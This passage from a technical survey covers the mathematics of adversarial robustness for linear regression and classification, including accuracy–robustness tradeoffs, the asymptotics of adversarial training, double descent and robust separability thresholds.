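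Above the threshold, the lowest adversarial risk stays at V² + σ², however strong the attack is. A model there can have the best possible adversarial risk and still contain no information about the output, so comparing the robustness of linear models is informative only below the threshold.

Zero is the best choice only among linear predictors. A nonlinear predictor can output a small constant with the sign of ⟨x, θ₀⟩ when |⟨x, θ₀⟩| exceeds a cutoff, and zero otherwise. If the cutoff is high enough and the constant small enough, this predictor has slightly lower adversarial risk than the zero predictor at any budget, because an attacker can rarely make its output worse than zero. The frontier therefore limits only algorithms that output a linear predictor.

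### Why unlimited data do not remove the tradeoff

The standard risk is flat at its minimum, θ₀, but the adversarial risk is not flat there. Shrinking θ₀ to cθ₀, with c slightly below 1, lowers the attack terms by an amount proportional to 1 − c and raises the standard risk by an amount proportional to only (1 − c)². Some shrinkage therefore lowers the adversarial risk whenever there is noise and θ₀ and ε are nonzero. The same argument works for other attack norms and for correlated Gaussian inputs. More data does not remove the tradeoff, because the standard and adversarial risks are different objectives.

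Removing the noise does change the result. With σ = 0, the true weights make no errors on clean data, and s equals ‖θ − θ₀‖₂, which has a kink at θ₀. Moving away from θ₀ now raises the cross term 2kεs‖θ‖₂ in proportion to the distance moved. For isotropic inputs and ℓ2 attacks, this increase outweighs the benefit of shorter weights when ε ≤ √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so the true weights minimize both risks and there is no tradeoff. For ℓ∞ attacks, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.798/√m, where m is the number of nonzero true weights.

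Classification can also avoid this tradeoff, because multiplying all weights by a positive constant does not change the predicted labels. For two equally common Gaussian classes with isotropic noise and ℓ2 attacks, the same weight direction is best on both clean and attacked data. This may not hold if the inputs are correlated or the attacks use another norm.

### Correlated inputs and ridge regression

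When the inputs have a general covariance matrix Σ, the error part of the standard risk becomes (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀). Errors along directions in which the inputs vary a lot now add more to the risk, while an ℓ2 attacker can still perturb the inputs equally far in every direction. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) studied this case for Gaussian inputs in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*. They assume that the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the input variances along its principal directions, stay between two positive constants as the dimension grows, and they measure errors against the noise-free output ⟨x, θ₀⟩.

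Their main result on the optimum is that the weights with the lowest adversarial risk have the form

θ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀,

which is the solution of ridge regression with unlimited data and penalty λ. (Here λ is the size of the penalty and no longer the importance of clean data.) Ridge regression multiplies the component of θ₀ along a direction with variance v by v/(v + λ). It shrinks low-variance directions most, since they contribute little to the prediction but lengthen the weight vector just as much as other directions. In the isotropic case all directions shrink equally, which gives cθ₀ again.

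Two thresholds determine λ. The true weights are optimal (λ = 0) up to

ε₁ = √(2/π) · ‖θ₀‖₂ / √(θ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹θ₀),

and zero is optimal from

ε₂ = √(π/2) · ‖Σθ₀‖₂ / √(θ₀ᵀΣθ₀).

Between the two thresholds, a single equation determines λ. For isotropic inputs the thresholds are 0.798 and 1.253, so partial shrinkage is best only for a narrow range of budgets ε. Unequal variances widen this range. With two uncorrelated inputs of variance 4 and ¼ and equal true weights, it runs from 0.55 to 2.44. At ε ≈ 1.35 the optimal penalty is λ = 1, which keeps 80 percent of the first weight and 20 percent of the second, so the robust optimum points in a different direction from θ₀.

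Xing and colleagues remark that the risk has similar properties when they measure errors against the noisy output instead. The ridge form still holds, but the lower threshold disappears because, with noise, some shrinkage helps at every positive budget. The upper threshold becomes √(π/2)‖Σθ₀‖₂/√(θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ + σ²).

The ridge form also suggests estimating the robust optimum in two stages, by first estimating θ₀ and Σ with standard methods and then applying the formula. Xing and colleagues prove that this procedure converges when the number of samples grows sufficiently faster than the dimension. They also found a source of error that ordinary regression does not have. Without noise (σ = 0), slightly more samples than dimensions are enough to determine θ₀ exactly, but the learner still has to estimate Σ to find the robust optimum. The worst-case squared error in the robust weights is therefore still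 of order d/n. Additional inputs without outputs reduce this part of the error, since estimating Σ does not require outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training with a suitable budget can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso when there are more samples than weights and the inputs are symmetrically distributed around zero.

### General norms

For other attack norms, the dual norm ‖θ‖∗ replaces the Euclidean length in the risk formula, and the optimum usually has no closed form. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) gives an answer that is correct only up to a constant factor, which allows it to cover any attack norm and any positive definite covariance matrix, with Gaussian inputs and noise. The 2024 conference version is titled *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*.

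They drop the cross term from the adversarial risk, which changes it by a factor of at most 1.80. This leaves a regularized problem:

minimize over θ: (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀) + λ‖θ‖∗².

Their first theorem states that the solution with λ = ε² has an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The bound on the cross term shows that this factor is at most 1.80. For ℓ2 attacks this solution is ridge regression with an explicit penalty. In the worked example above, λ = 0.25 gives c = 0.8 and an adversarial risk of 1.851, 5 percent above the minimum. For ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the solution reduces every weight by the same amount and sets the smallest weights to zero.

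The second theorem concerns predictors that must also be accurate, meaning that their standard risk may exceed σ² by at most τ² times the signal variance θ₀ᵀΣθ₀. Dohmatob and Scetbon define a "free lunch" threshold for τ, the value at which the solution with λ = ε² just meets this limit. If τ is at or above the threshold, the accuracy requirement raises the lowest achievable adversarial risk by at most a constant factor. If τ is below it, the best choice up to a constant is the solution with a smaller λ whose standard risk exactly equals the limit.

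For isotropic inputs and ℓ2 attacks, the threshold is ε²/(1 + ε²). At ε = 0.5 this is 0.2, which allows an increase in standard risk of 0.04 when V = 1. The name "free lunch" overstates the result, because on the exact frontier adversarial risk can still fall from 1.851 to 1.758 if standard risk rises further. A constant-factor theorem is too coarse to distinguish differences of this size, but it is useful for finding cases where accurate predictors are worse by orders of magnitude.

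### When accuracy and robustness conflict strongly

In one such case, the input variances fall off quickly across directions but the true weights do not. Dohmatob and Scetbon assume that the k-th principal direction has variance of order k^(−b), with b > 1, and squared true weight of order k^(−a). For a > 1, the length of θ₀ stays bounded as the dimension grows, and the true weights are robust to small ℓ2 attacks up to a constant factor. For a ≤ 1, the length of θ₀ grows without limit, and so does its adversarial risk at any fixed budget.

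Take b = 2 and a = 0, so that the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and every true weight is 1. Let there be a million directions, no noise and a budget of ε = 0.01, which is less than 1 percent of a typical input's length. A simple robust predictor keeps the true weights in the first K directions and sets the rest to zero. The Gaussian formula gives these risks:

| Directions kept | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
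|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.02 |
| All 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 |

Directions beyond the first hundred contribute almost nothing to accuracy, but each adds as much to the squared length of the weights as the first one does. Keeping only the first 100 directions loses about 0.6 percent of the signal variance and reduces the adversarial risk by a factor of almost 3,000. Dohmatob and Scetbon simulated ordinary least squares under such power laws in 10,000 dimensions. With more samples, its adversarial risk approached that of the true weights, which was close to optimal for a > 1 and far from optimal for a < 1.

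ℓ∞ attacks can produce the same conflict even when the inputs are isotropic. In another of their examples, the true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their Euclidean length stays bounded, but their ℓ1 norm grows like log d. With a million inputs, no noise and ε = 0.05, the true weights have an adversarial risk of 0.52. Keeping only the 50 largest weights reduces it to 0.12.

Both examples have a large value of

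η = ‖Σθ₀‖ · ‖θ₀‖∗ / θ₀ᵀΣθ₀,

where ‖·‖ is the attack norm. This number is never below 1, and it equals 1 for isotropic inputs and ℓ2 attacks. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that if η stays bounded as the dimension grows, either the true weights or the zero predictor is always within a constant factor of the lowest adversarial risk. Partial shrinkage can then bring only modest gains. In the power-law example η is about 630, and in the ℓ∞ example it is almost 9.

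An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Robust Linear Regression: Gradient-descent, Early-stopping, and Beyond* (2023), shows that ordinary gradient descent can find nearly optimal weights for ℓ2 attacks if it stops early enough. For attacks that can change the data more in some directions than in others, the same procedure can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor, unless the learner first transforms the data to match the attack.

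### Limits for any predictor and any distribution

These results all assume Gaussian inputs and linear predictors. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, drops both assumptions. The argument starts from the fact that if an attack can move a prediction by some distance, the clean and the attacked prediction cannot both be close to the same output. For the squared loss and any predictor f, Bahmani obtains

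standard risk + adversarial risk ≥ ⅓ · E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of (f(x + Δ) − f(x))² ].

The right-hand side measures how sharply f changes near a typical input. If every accurate predictor changes sharply, none can be robust. For a linear predictor, the right-hand side is ε²‖θ‖∗²/3.

Predicting a constant would satisfy this inequality easily, so a second theorem also takes into account that an accurate predictor has to vary about as much as the output does. It uses the largest ratio C, over all predictors under consideration, between the variance of a predictor's output and the mean squared change that an attacker can cause in it. Bahmani compares C to the Poincaré constant of a distribution, which bounds a function's variance in terms of its average squared slope. For the squared loss, Bahmani's proof gives

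3C · adversarial risk + (1 + 3C) · standard risk ≥ ⅓ · (variance of the output).

The published statement of the theorem omits the factor in front of the adversarial risk, but without that factor the inequality can fail at small budgets.

For linear predictors, ℓ2 attacks and inputs with identity covariance, C = 1/ε². So if the signal is much stronger than the noise, both risks can stay within a constant factor of σ² only when ε is at most of order σ/V. This agrees with the Gaussian formula up to constants, but the inequality can be much looser. For V = 10 and σ = 1, it rules out both risks being below 2 only when ε exceeds 0.62, while the exact formula rules this out from about 0.048.

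For ℓ∞ attacks, Bahmani states that the tolerable budget shrinks like 1/√d. This is correct when the true weights are spread over all coordinates, but not in general. The derivation takes the largest possible ratio of ‖θ‖₂² to ‖θ‖₁² to be 1/d, which is in fact the smallest. The largest is 1, reached by a vector with a single nonzero weight. If the output depends on only a few inputs, a linear predictor can therefore remain accurate under ℓ∞ budgets that do not shrink with the dimension.

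## Linear regression: what adversarial training achieves from finite data

The frontier describes what is possible with unlimited data. With a finite number of samples per dimension, the trained weights also differ from the best ones because they contain noise from the training sample. The exact theory shows how adversarial training handles this noise and how far from the frontier its results are.

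### What the theorem computes

The main theorem of Javanmard and colleagues covers the squared loss, ℓ2 attacks and standard Gaussian inputs. Given the sample ratio δ, the noise level σ, the length V of the true weights and the training budget ε_train, the five-scalar problem derived earlier gives the limits of the distance α between the trained and true weights and of the length ‖θ̂‖₂ of the trained weights. The theorem holds for every δ if ε_train is positive, but requires δ > 1 if ε_train is zero.

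As before, let s² = σ² + α² be the standard risk, and let κ measure how far a single training point can move the fit toward itself. Training fits a point exactly if its residual, under a model trained without that point, would be smaller than some multiple t of s. The theorem's formula for the length is

‖θ̂‖₂ = t · s / (κ · ε_train).

A corollary gives the adversarial risk by substituting s and ‖θ̂‖₂ into the Gaussian risk formula, which is the only place the test budget ε_test appears. A tradeoff curve fixes ε_test and varies the training budget ε_train, and each value of ε_train gives one pair of standard and adversarial risks.

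For δ > 1, the curve starts at ordinary least squares. It ends at the zero predictor, which Ribeiro and colleagues show to be the solution of adversarial training exactly when ε_train is at least ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₁, where y is the vector of training outputs. For Gaussian data in the proportional limit, this threshold becomes

√(π/2) · √( V²/(V² + σ²) + 1/δ ).

With V = σ = 1, the simulated attack budget needed to push all the weights to zero is 1.98 at δ = 0.5, 1.25 at δ = 2 and 0.97 at δ = 10. With unlimited data it falls to 0.886, the budget at which predicting zero becomes the best a linear predictor can do. The required budget is higher when data are scarce because the outputs then correlate with the inputs partly by chance.

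### A baseline without adversarial training

For ordinary least squares, the standard and adversarial risks follow from formulas already given. The squared length of the weights is V² + σ²/(δ − 1), because estimation error adds to the length of the true weights. With V = σ = 1, the squared length and the standard risk both equal δ/(δ − 1), so the adversarial risk for ε_test = 0.5 is 2.048 · δ/(δ − 1).

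| | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, δ = 2 | 2 | 4.10 |
| Least squares, δ = 10 | 1.11 | 2.28 |
| Zero predictor | 2 | 2 |

On clean data, least squares with two samples per dimension is no better than always predicting zero, and under attack it is twice as bad. With ten samples per dimension, it removes almost all the avoidable error on clean data, but under attack it is still worse than predicting zero. More data cannot change this, because even the true weights have an adversarial risk of 2.048, which is higher than the zero predictor's.

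*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reports a similar failure in nonparametric regression, where the predictor may be any function and the input dimension d stays fixed. Once the attack radius exceeds about (log n / n)^(1/d), the adversarial risk of estimators that fit the training data very closely grows without limit, while the risk of the zero predictor stays bounded.

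### The tradeoff curves

The following pairs of standard and adversarial risk come from solving the limiting equations for V = σ = 1 and ε_test = 0.5, the example Javanmard and colleagues simulated in 1,000 dimensions. For δ = 0.5, the first row gives the risks of the exact fit with the smallest weights, which is the limit of adversarial training as its budget goes to zero.

| Training budget | δ = 0.5 | δ = 2 | δ = 10 | Unlimited data |
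|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50, 4.42 | 2.00, 4.10 | 1.11, 2.28 | 1.00, 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.50, 4.42 | 1.53, 2.87 | 1.12, 1.98 | 1.05, 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.40, 4.20 | 1.42, 2.31 | 1.25, 1.84 | 1.23, 1.76 |
| 0.75 | 2.13, 3.54 | 1.49, 2.05 | 1.56, 1.86 | 1.65, 1.86 |
| 1 | 1.90, 2.92 | 1.70, 1.97 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |

At δ = 2, increasing the training budget from zero to about 0.5 lowers both the adversarial and the standard risk. Beyond that point, a larger budget lowers the adversarial risk but raises the standard risk. At δ = 10, this tradeoff begins at a much smaller budget.

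For a test budget of 0.5, the training budget with the lowest adversarial risk is larger, at about 0.6 for δ = 10 and about 1 for δ = 2. Training makes residuals on the training points smaller than residuals on fresh data, so an attack during training does less damage than an attack of the same size on fresh data. A larger training budget compensates for this and suppresses more of the noise in the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues found in numerical experiments that the best training budget sometimes differs from the test budget.

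When data are scarce, adversarial training does little or no better than the zero predictor, even with the best budget. At δ = 2, the lowest adversarial risk on the curve is about 1.97, compared with 2 for the zero predictor. At δ = 0.5, the curve approaches 2 from above and never goes below it.

As δ grows, the curves approach the Pareto frontier. Javanmard and colleagues prove that for every point on the frontier there is a training budget whose limiting risks converge to that point. This happens because, with unlimited data, the average training loss becomes the adversarial risk at budget ε_train. Its minimizer is a shrunken copy of θ₀, and raising ε_train from 0 to ε_test traces the whole frontier by lowering the shrinkage factor from 1 to about 0.517 in this example. Budgets above ε_test shrink the weights too far and raise both risks. At δ = 10 the curve is already close to the frontier,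 with a lowest adversarial risk of 1.83 compared with 1.76.

### From help to harm on clean data

The effect of adversarial training on standard risk also changes with the amount of data, as the table shows. At δ = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.50 to a minimum of about 1.80, at budgets between 1.25 and 1.5, before rising to 2. At δ = 2, it falls from 2 to 1.42. At δ = 10, it dips from 1.11 to just under 1.10 and then climbs steeply. Javanmard and colleagues find the same change in simulations averaged over 100 random data sets, and report that at δ = 10 harm begins at a budget of about 0.15.

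For small budgets and δ > 1, they also give the slope of the standard risk at ε_train = 0:

−2√(2/π) · σ³δ^(3/2) / ( (δ − 1)² · √(σ² + V²(δ − 1)) ).

With V = σ = 1, the slope is about −176 at δ = 1.1, −3.2 at δ = 2 and −0.2 at δ = 10. It is negative for every finite δ > 1 when there is noise, so a small enough amount of adversarial training always improves performance on clean data. When data is plentiful, however, the gain is tiny, and only a small amount can be used without hurting clean performance.

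For δ < 1, the curve starts out nearly flat, because adversarial training with a small budget still returns the smallest exact fit. At δ = 0.5, a budget of 0.25 barely changes the risk, and most of the improvement comes between budgets of 0.5 and 1.25. Closer to δ = 1, the risk starts much higher and falls at smaller budgets.

The mechanism is the one behind ridge regression. Shrinking the weights reduces their variance, meaning their random variation from one training sample to another, but adds bias, a systematic error toward zero. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, give an exact formula for ridge regression with standard Gaussian inputs. With penalty λ‖θ‖₂² added to the sum of squared residuals, the expected standard risk is

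σ² + E Σᵢ (V²λ²/d + σ²gᵢ²) / (gᵢ² + λ)²,

where g₁, …, g_d are the singular values of the data matrix, padded with zeros if n < d. The term with V² is the bias and the term with σ²gᵢ² is the variance. For δ > 1, a small penalty reduces the variance in proportion to λ, while the bias grows only like λ², so a little shrinkage pays. The reduction is largest when some singular values are close to zero, as happens near δ = 1. With many samples per dimension, all the gᵢ² are large and there is little variance left to remove.

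Nakkiran and colleagues show that the best ridge penalty is λ = dσ²/V² for any number of samples. With this penalty and V = σ = 1, the standard risk tends to 1 + (√(δ² + 4) − δ)/2 in the proportional limit, which is 1.78 at δ = 0.5, 1.41 at δ = 2 and 1.099 at δ = 10. Adversarial training with the best budget comes within about 1 percent of all three values. At δ = 10, even optimally tuned ridge regression improves on least squares by only 1 percent, which explains why the curve there is almost flat at first.

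The harm also sets in earlier with more data because of how the attack term scales. Setting the derivative of the adversarial training loss to zero shows that this term pulls the weights toward zero like a ridge penalty of size

n · ε_train · (a/‖θ̂‖₂ + ε_train),

where a is the mean absolute training residual. At a fixed budget, this penalty grows roughly in proportion to n, whereas the best ridge penalty does not grow with n at all. A budget that is about right at δ = 2 is therefore several times too large at δ = 10. The comparison is not exact, since the adversarial loss also weights residuals differently from the squared loss, but it predicts the right order of magnitude for the best budget.

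### Why the double-descent peak moves

Plotting the standard risk against d/n instead of the training budget gives a double-descent curve. Without an attack, the peak is at d/n = 1, where the risk is infinite. Javanmard and colleagues found that a peak remains under adversarial training, and that it moves to higher d/n as the budget grows. Their simulations show the same shift. For V = σ = 1, the limiting equations give these standard risks:

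| d/n | No attack | ε_train = 0.25 | ε_train = 0.5 | Share of points fitted exactly at ε_train = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 8% |
| 1 | infinite | 2.87 | 1.88 | 27% |
| 1.25 | 5.20 | 3.67 | 2.19 | 43% |
| 1.67 | 2.90 | 2.89 | 2.47 | 72% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 87% |
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | over 99% |

As the budget rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the peak moves from about d/n = 1.3 to about 1.7, and its height falls from about 3.7 to 2.5. At a budget of 1, only a faint hump remains, with a risk of about 2.06.

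The last column suggests an explanation. The peak occurs where the model fits most of its training points, including their noise, but needs large weights to do so. In ordinary regression, this happens as soon as d reaches n. In adversarial training, an exact fit still has a loss of ε_train²‖θ‖₂² per training point, which is large just past d = n. The smallest exact fit has squared length δV² + σ²δ/(1 − δ), which is 10.9 at d/n = 1.1. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, its worst-case training loss is 0.25 · 10.9 ≈ 2.7 per point, more than the zero predictor's loss of 2. Adversarial training therefore leaves some residuals to keep the weights smaller, which also reduces the effect of noise on them.

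As d/n increases further, the learner can spread the weights over more coordinates, so it can fit the data exactly with a shorter weight vector and a lower adversarial loss. At d/n = 4, the shortest weight vector that fits exactly has squared length 0.58 and an adversarial loss of only 0.15 per point. Training then fits almost every point, and the attack has practically no effect on the standard risk. A larger attack budget penalizes long weight vectors more, so this change happens at a higher d/n.

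Finite-sample results agree. Ribeiro and colleagues fixed n = 60 and computed the largest budget at which adversarial training still returns the smallest exact fit. In their Gaussian example, this threshold rose as they added features. The threshold depends on the training point that is hardest to fit, so it shrinks slowly as n and d grow together. In the limit, the share of exactly fitted points is therefore more informative than whether the model fits all of them.

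The peak appears because the budget stays fixed while the amount of data changes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that for ridge regression with the best penalty, the expected risk never rises as samples are added, and the same holds for every fixed penalty above the best one. Javanmard and colleagues do not prove a corresponding result for adversarial training with a tuned budget.

The curve also does not justify using large models, because each value of d/n is a separate problem with its own inputs and true weights. Raising d/n therefore adds weights to estimate, not just capacity. Javanmard and colleagues find that the standard risk in their model is lowest below the interpolation threshold, whose position depends on the budget. Hastie and colleagues show that, without attacks, the lowest risk can lie past the threshold in two cases that the theorem for adversarial training does not include: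 when the model initially lacks some relevant inputs, and when many inputs are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives the risks of one training method and does not determine the best tradeoff any method could achieve at the same δ. The Pareto frontier is a lower bound, but no method can reach it from finite noisy data without some prior knowledge of θ₀. The lower bound of Xing and colleagues for weights without special structure applies to every estimator, but it requires n to grow faster than d, which excludes a fixed δ.

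If every direction of θ₀ is equally likely, a Bayesian calculation fills this gap for linear predictors. After seeing the data, a learner who knows V and σ can describe θ₀ by a Gaussian distribution centered on the ridge solution with penalty dσ²/V². Choosing a robust predictor is the same problem as with unlimited data, except that the ridge solution replaces θ₀ and the remaining uncertainty about θ₀ adds to the noise. The best predictors are therefore scaled-down copies of the ridge solution. In the running example, their lowest adversarial risk is 1.95 at δ = 2 and 1.82 at δ = 10, compared with about 1.97 and 1.83 for adversarial training. Below δ ≈ 0.79, no method improves on predicting zero.

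Adversarial training thus leaves little room for improvement in this example if the learner picks the right budget. The theorem does not give a way to find that budget from data. A learner who knows more about θ₀, for instance that most of its entries are zero, could beat this benchmark.

The proof also gives no rate of convergence to the frontier, because it first lets n and d grow at fixed δ and only then lets δ grow. Javanmard and colleagues state that their analysis extends to correlated Gaussian inputs, but do not derive the extension. Their theorem does not cover ℓ∞ attacks either.

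## Binary classification: the robust separability threshold and exact accuracies

When the training data are robustly separable, scaling up the separating weights drives a classifier's worst-case training loss to zero. In the proportional limit, such weights almost always exist when the sample ratio δ is below a threshold δ\* and almost never above it. The exact theory therefore has two theorems, one for each side of the threshold.

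### Accuracy with two Gaussian classes

In the two-Gaussian model of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, an input with label y has the form x = yμ + z, where z is Gaussian noise. In the simplest case, the noise coordinates are independent with unit variance. The margin y⟨x, θ⟩ is then Gaussian with mean ⟨μ, θ⟩ and standard deviation ‖θ‖₂, whatever the label. An attack lowers it by ε_test‖θ‖∗, and the model still labels the point correctly if the result is positive. This gives

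standard accuracy = Φ( ⟨μ, θ⟩ / ‖θ‖₂ ),

robust accuracy = Φ( (⟨μ, θ⟩ − ε_test‖θ‖∗) / ‖θ‖₂ ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function (written F earlier). The formulas hold in any dimension and for any way of choosing θ. The proportions of the two classes do not matter, because the margin has the same distribution in both.

For ℓ2 attacks, let V be the length of μ and ρ the cosine of the angle between θ and μ. The standard accuracy is Φ(Vρ) and the robust accuracy is Φ(Vρ − ε_test). With V = 2, ε_test = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, they are Φ(1.6) = 94.5 percent and Φ(1.1) = 86.4 percent.

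Both accuracies rise with ρ, so a classifier in the direction of μ maximizes both, at 97.7 and 93.3 percent in this example. Accuracy falls below these values only when the classifier points in a different direction.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, different weights maximize standard and robust accuracy. When V = 1, the entries of the mean vector μ look Gaussian, and the attack budget is 0.5/√d, weights along μ have a standard accuracy of 84.1 percent and a robust accuracy of 72.6 percent. The most robust weights come from moving each entry of μ toward zero by 0.5/√d, with entries smaller than that in magnitude set to zero. Their standard accuracy is 83.0 percent and their robust accuracy is 74.1 percent.

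### Robust separability and the maximum-margin direction

The training data are robustly separable if some θ satisfies

yᵢ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ − ε_train‖θ‖∗ > 0 for every training point i.

The training data are robustly separable if a single hyperplane through the origin keeps every training point, and every input an attacker could turn it into, on the correct side. Each weight vector of dual norm 1 has a smallest margin on the training data. If K is the largest of these smallest margins, the data are robustly separable exactly when ε_train < K.

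With the logistic or exponential loss, robustly separable data leave the training problem without a finite minimizer, since larger weights always lower the loss. Accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights, but many directions separate the data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use earlier results on gradient descent to show that, with small enough steps, its direction converges to that of the solution of

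minimize ‖θ‖₂ subject to yᵢ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ − ε_train‖θ‖∗ ≥ 1 for every i.

This solution is a maximum-margin classifier. For ℓ∞ attacks, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes the solution's direction as the ordinary maximum-margin direction of an extended data set that contains every allowed perturbation of every training point. The problem involves both the dual norm, which comes from the attack, and the Euclidean norm, which comes from gradient descent.

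For ℓ2 attacks the two norms coincide, so the training budget ε_train does not affect the direction of the solution. A unit vector whose smallest margin on the training data is M must be scaled by 1/(M − ε_train) to satisfy the constraints. The shortest solution therefore always has the largest M, as in training without an attack.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also list the hinge loss as covered by the convergence result, but in their appendix they verify the conditions only for the logistic and exponential losses. The hinge loss does not meet them. It is zero once every margin is large enough, so gradient descent can stop at weights that do not have the maximum margin.

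### The threshold for ℓ2 attacks

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem gives the threshold. Consider a weight vector of length 1 with cosine ρ to the mean, and call (ε_train − yᵢ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩)₊ the shortfall of training point i, where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. Robust separation requires every shortfall to be zero. In the auxiliary problem, this is possible if some ρ makes the following expression negative:

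√δ · √E[(ε_train − Vρ + g)₊²] − √(1 − ρ²),

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. The first term measures the shortfalls that the classifier would have on fresh data. The second measures how far the learner can reduce them by fitting the noise in the training data, using the part of the weights perpendicular to the mean. Solving for δ gives

δ\* = max over ρ of (1 − ρ²) / E[(ε_train − Vρ + g)₊²].

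Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi state the same formula with t = ρ/√(1 − ρ²) as the variable and the budget as a multiple of V.

With no signal and no attack, V and ε_train are zero and the denominator is E[g₊²] = 1/2. The best ρ is then zero, so δ\* = 2. This agrees with Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a hyperplane can separate randomly labeled points up to about two points per dimension. For other values the formula gives these thresholds:

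| Training budget | V = 0 | V = 1 | V = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.70 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.51 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 2.10 |

The threshold falls as the budget grows because weights that separate the data under a large budget also separate them under any smaller one. At V = 2, a budget of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 20.7 to about 6 samples per dimension.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formula implies that, at a fixed budget, a longer mean vector raises the threshold, since classes that lie farther apart are easier to separate. They remark that one would expect a longer mean vector to lower it, which can hold if the budget grows in proportion to V, as it does in their notation. With ε_train = V/2, the threshold falls from 2 at V = 0 to 1.51 at V = 1, then rises to 2.10 at V = 2.

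### Spherical width and other attack norms

For other norms, the amount of noise that the learner can fit depends on the shape of the set of allowed weights. After rescaling, robust separability means that all margins exceed 1 for some weight vector with dual norm at most 1/ε_train. Write such a vector as z + tμ/V, where z is perpendicular to the mean and has length at most α. The general threshold is

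δ\* = max over α and t of ω(α, t)² / E[(1 − Vt + √(α² + t²) · g)₊²].

Here ω(α, t) is the limiting spherical width of the set of allowed vectors z. The spherical width of a set is the average, over random unit vectors u, of the largest inner product ⟨z, u⟩ that any z in the set achieves. It measures how well the learner can align the weights with random noise. (The published theorem prints a minimum over α and t, but the worked examples use a maximum, and the proof requires one.)

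Without an attack, the allowed set is a ball of radius α in the directions perpendicular to the mean, so its width is α. Under an ℓ2 attack, the set is still a ball, possibly a smaller one, so the formula simplifies. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the limit on ‖θ‖₁ mainly excludes vectors spread over all coordinates, and a random direction u is almost always spread this way. The best choice is then to set some weights to zero. For example, with purely random labels and an attack budget of 0.5/√d, the threshold is about 1.15, where about 27 percent of the separating weights are zero.

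The width depends on the mean vector's length and on how its entries are distributed. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi therefore assume that the entries of √d·μ follow some limiting distribution. They need a separate theorem for ℓ1 attacks, whose dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

### Limiting accuracies on either side of the threshold

Both theorems reduce the training problem to a convex-concave problem that has seven scalar variables below the threshold and six above it. Three of these variables describe the trained weights, and their values at the solution are unique.

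| Scalar | Below δ\* | Above δ\* |
|---|---|---|
| θ\* | Component of the weights along μ | The same |
| α\* | Total length of the weights | Length of the part perpendicular to μ |
| γ₀\* | Dual norm of the weights times the size of μ in the attack norm | The same |
| β\* | Size of the multipliers that enforce the margin constraints | Root-mean-square slope of the loss over the training points |
| The rest | Three multipliers that enforce the values of the dual norm, length and component along μ | Two auxiliary lengths, as in regression |

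Let L be the total length of the weights, which is α\* below the threshold and √(α\*² + θ\*²) above it. Let ε₀ be the test budget divided by the size of μ in the attack norm. The limits are

standard accuracy → Φ( Vθ\*/L ) and robust accuracy → Φ( (Vθ\* − ε₀γ₀\*)/L ).

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that using a different budget for testing than for training changes only ε₀ in the second formula. In simulations with 400 dimensions, averaged over 100 trials, the accuracies achieved by gradient descent closely matched the predictions.

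For ℓ2 attacks below the threshold, the problem reduces to finding the largest margin K for which some ρ satisfies

δ · E[(K − Vρ + g)₊²] ≤ 1 − ρ².

That ρ is the limiting cosine between the trained weights and the mean. The data are robustly separable for every training budget below K. For V = 2, the solutions are:

| Sample ratio δ | Largest margin K | Cosine ρ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε_test = 0.5 |
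|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 93.0% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 93.8% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 94.5% | 86.4% |

The last row is the example from the start of this section. With less data, the classifier has a larger margin on its training points, but much of that margin comes from fitting noise, and the classifier is less accurate on test points. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, found that less data also gives a larger margin and lower test accuracy without attacks. They called this counterintuitive because classical theory associates large margins with low test error.

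Zero adversarial training loss is therefore weak evidence of robustness. At δ = 1 and a budget of 1.4, a classifier can withstand every allowed attack on every training point, but its robust accuracy on test points is only 53 percent under the same budget.

### Finite weights above the threshold

Above δ\*, no weights achieve zero loss, and the minimizer is finite. The loss function now matters through its averaged Moreau envelope. For ℓ2 attacks, three scalars are enough: the two components of the weights and β. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that if there are several minimizers, they all have the same limiting accuracies.

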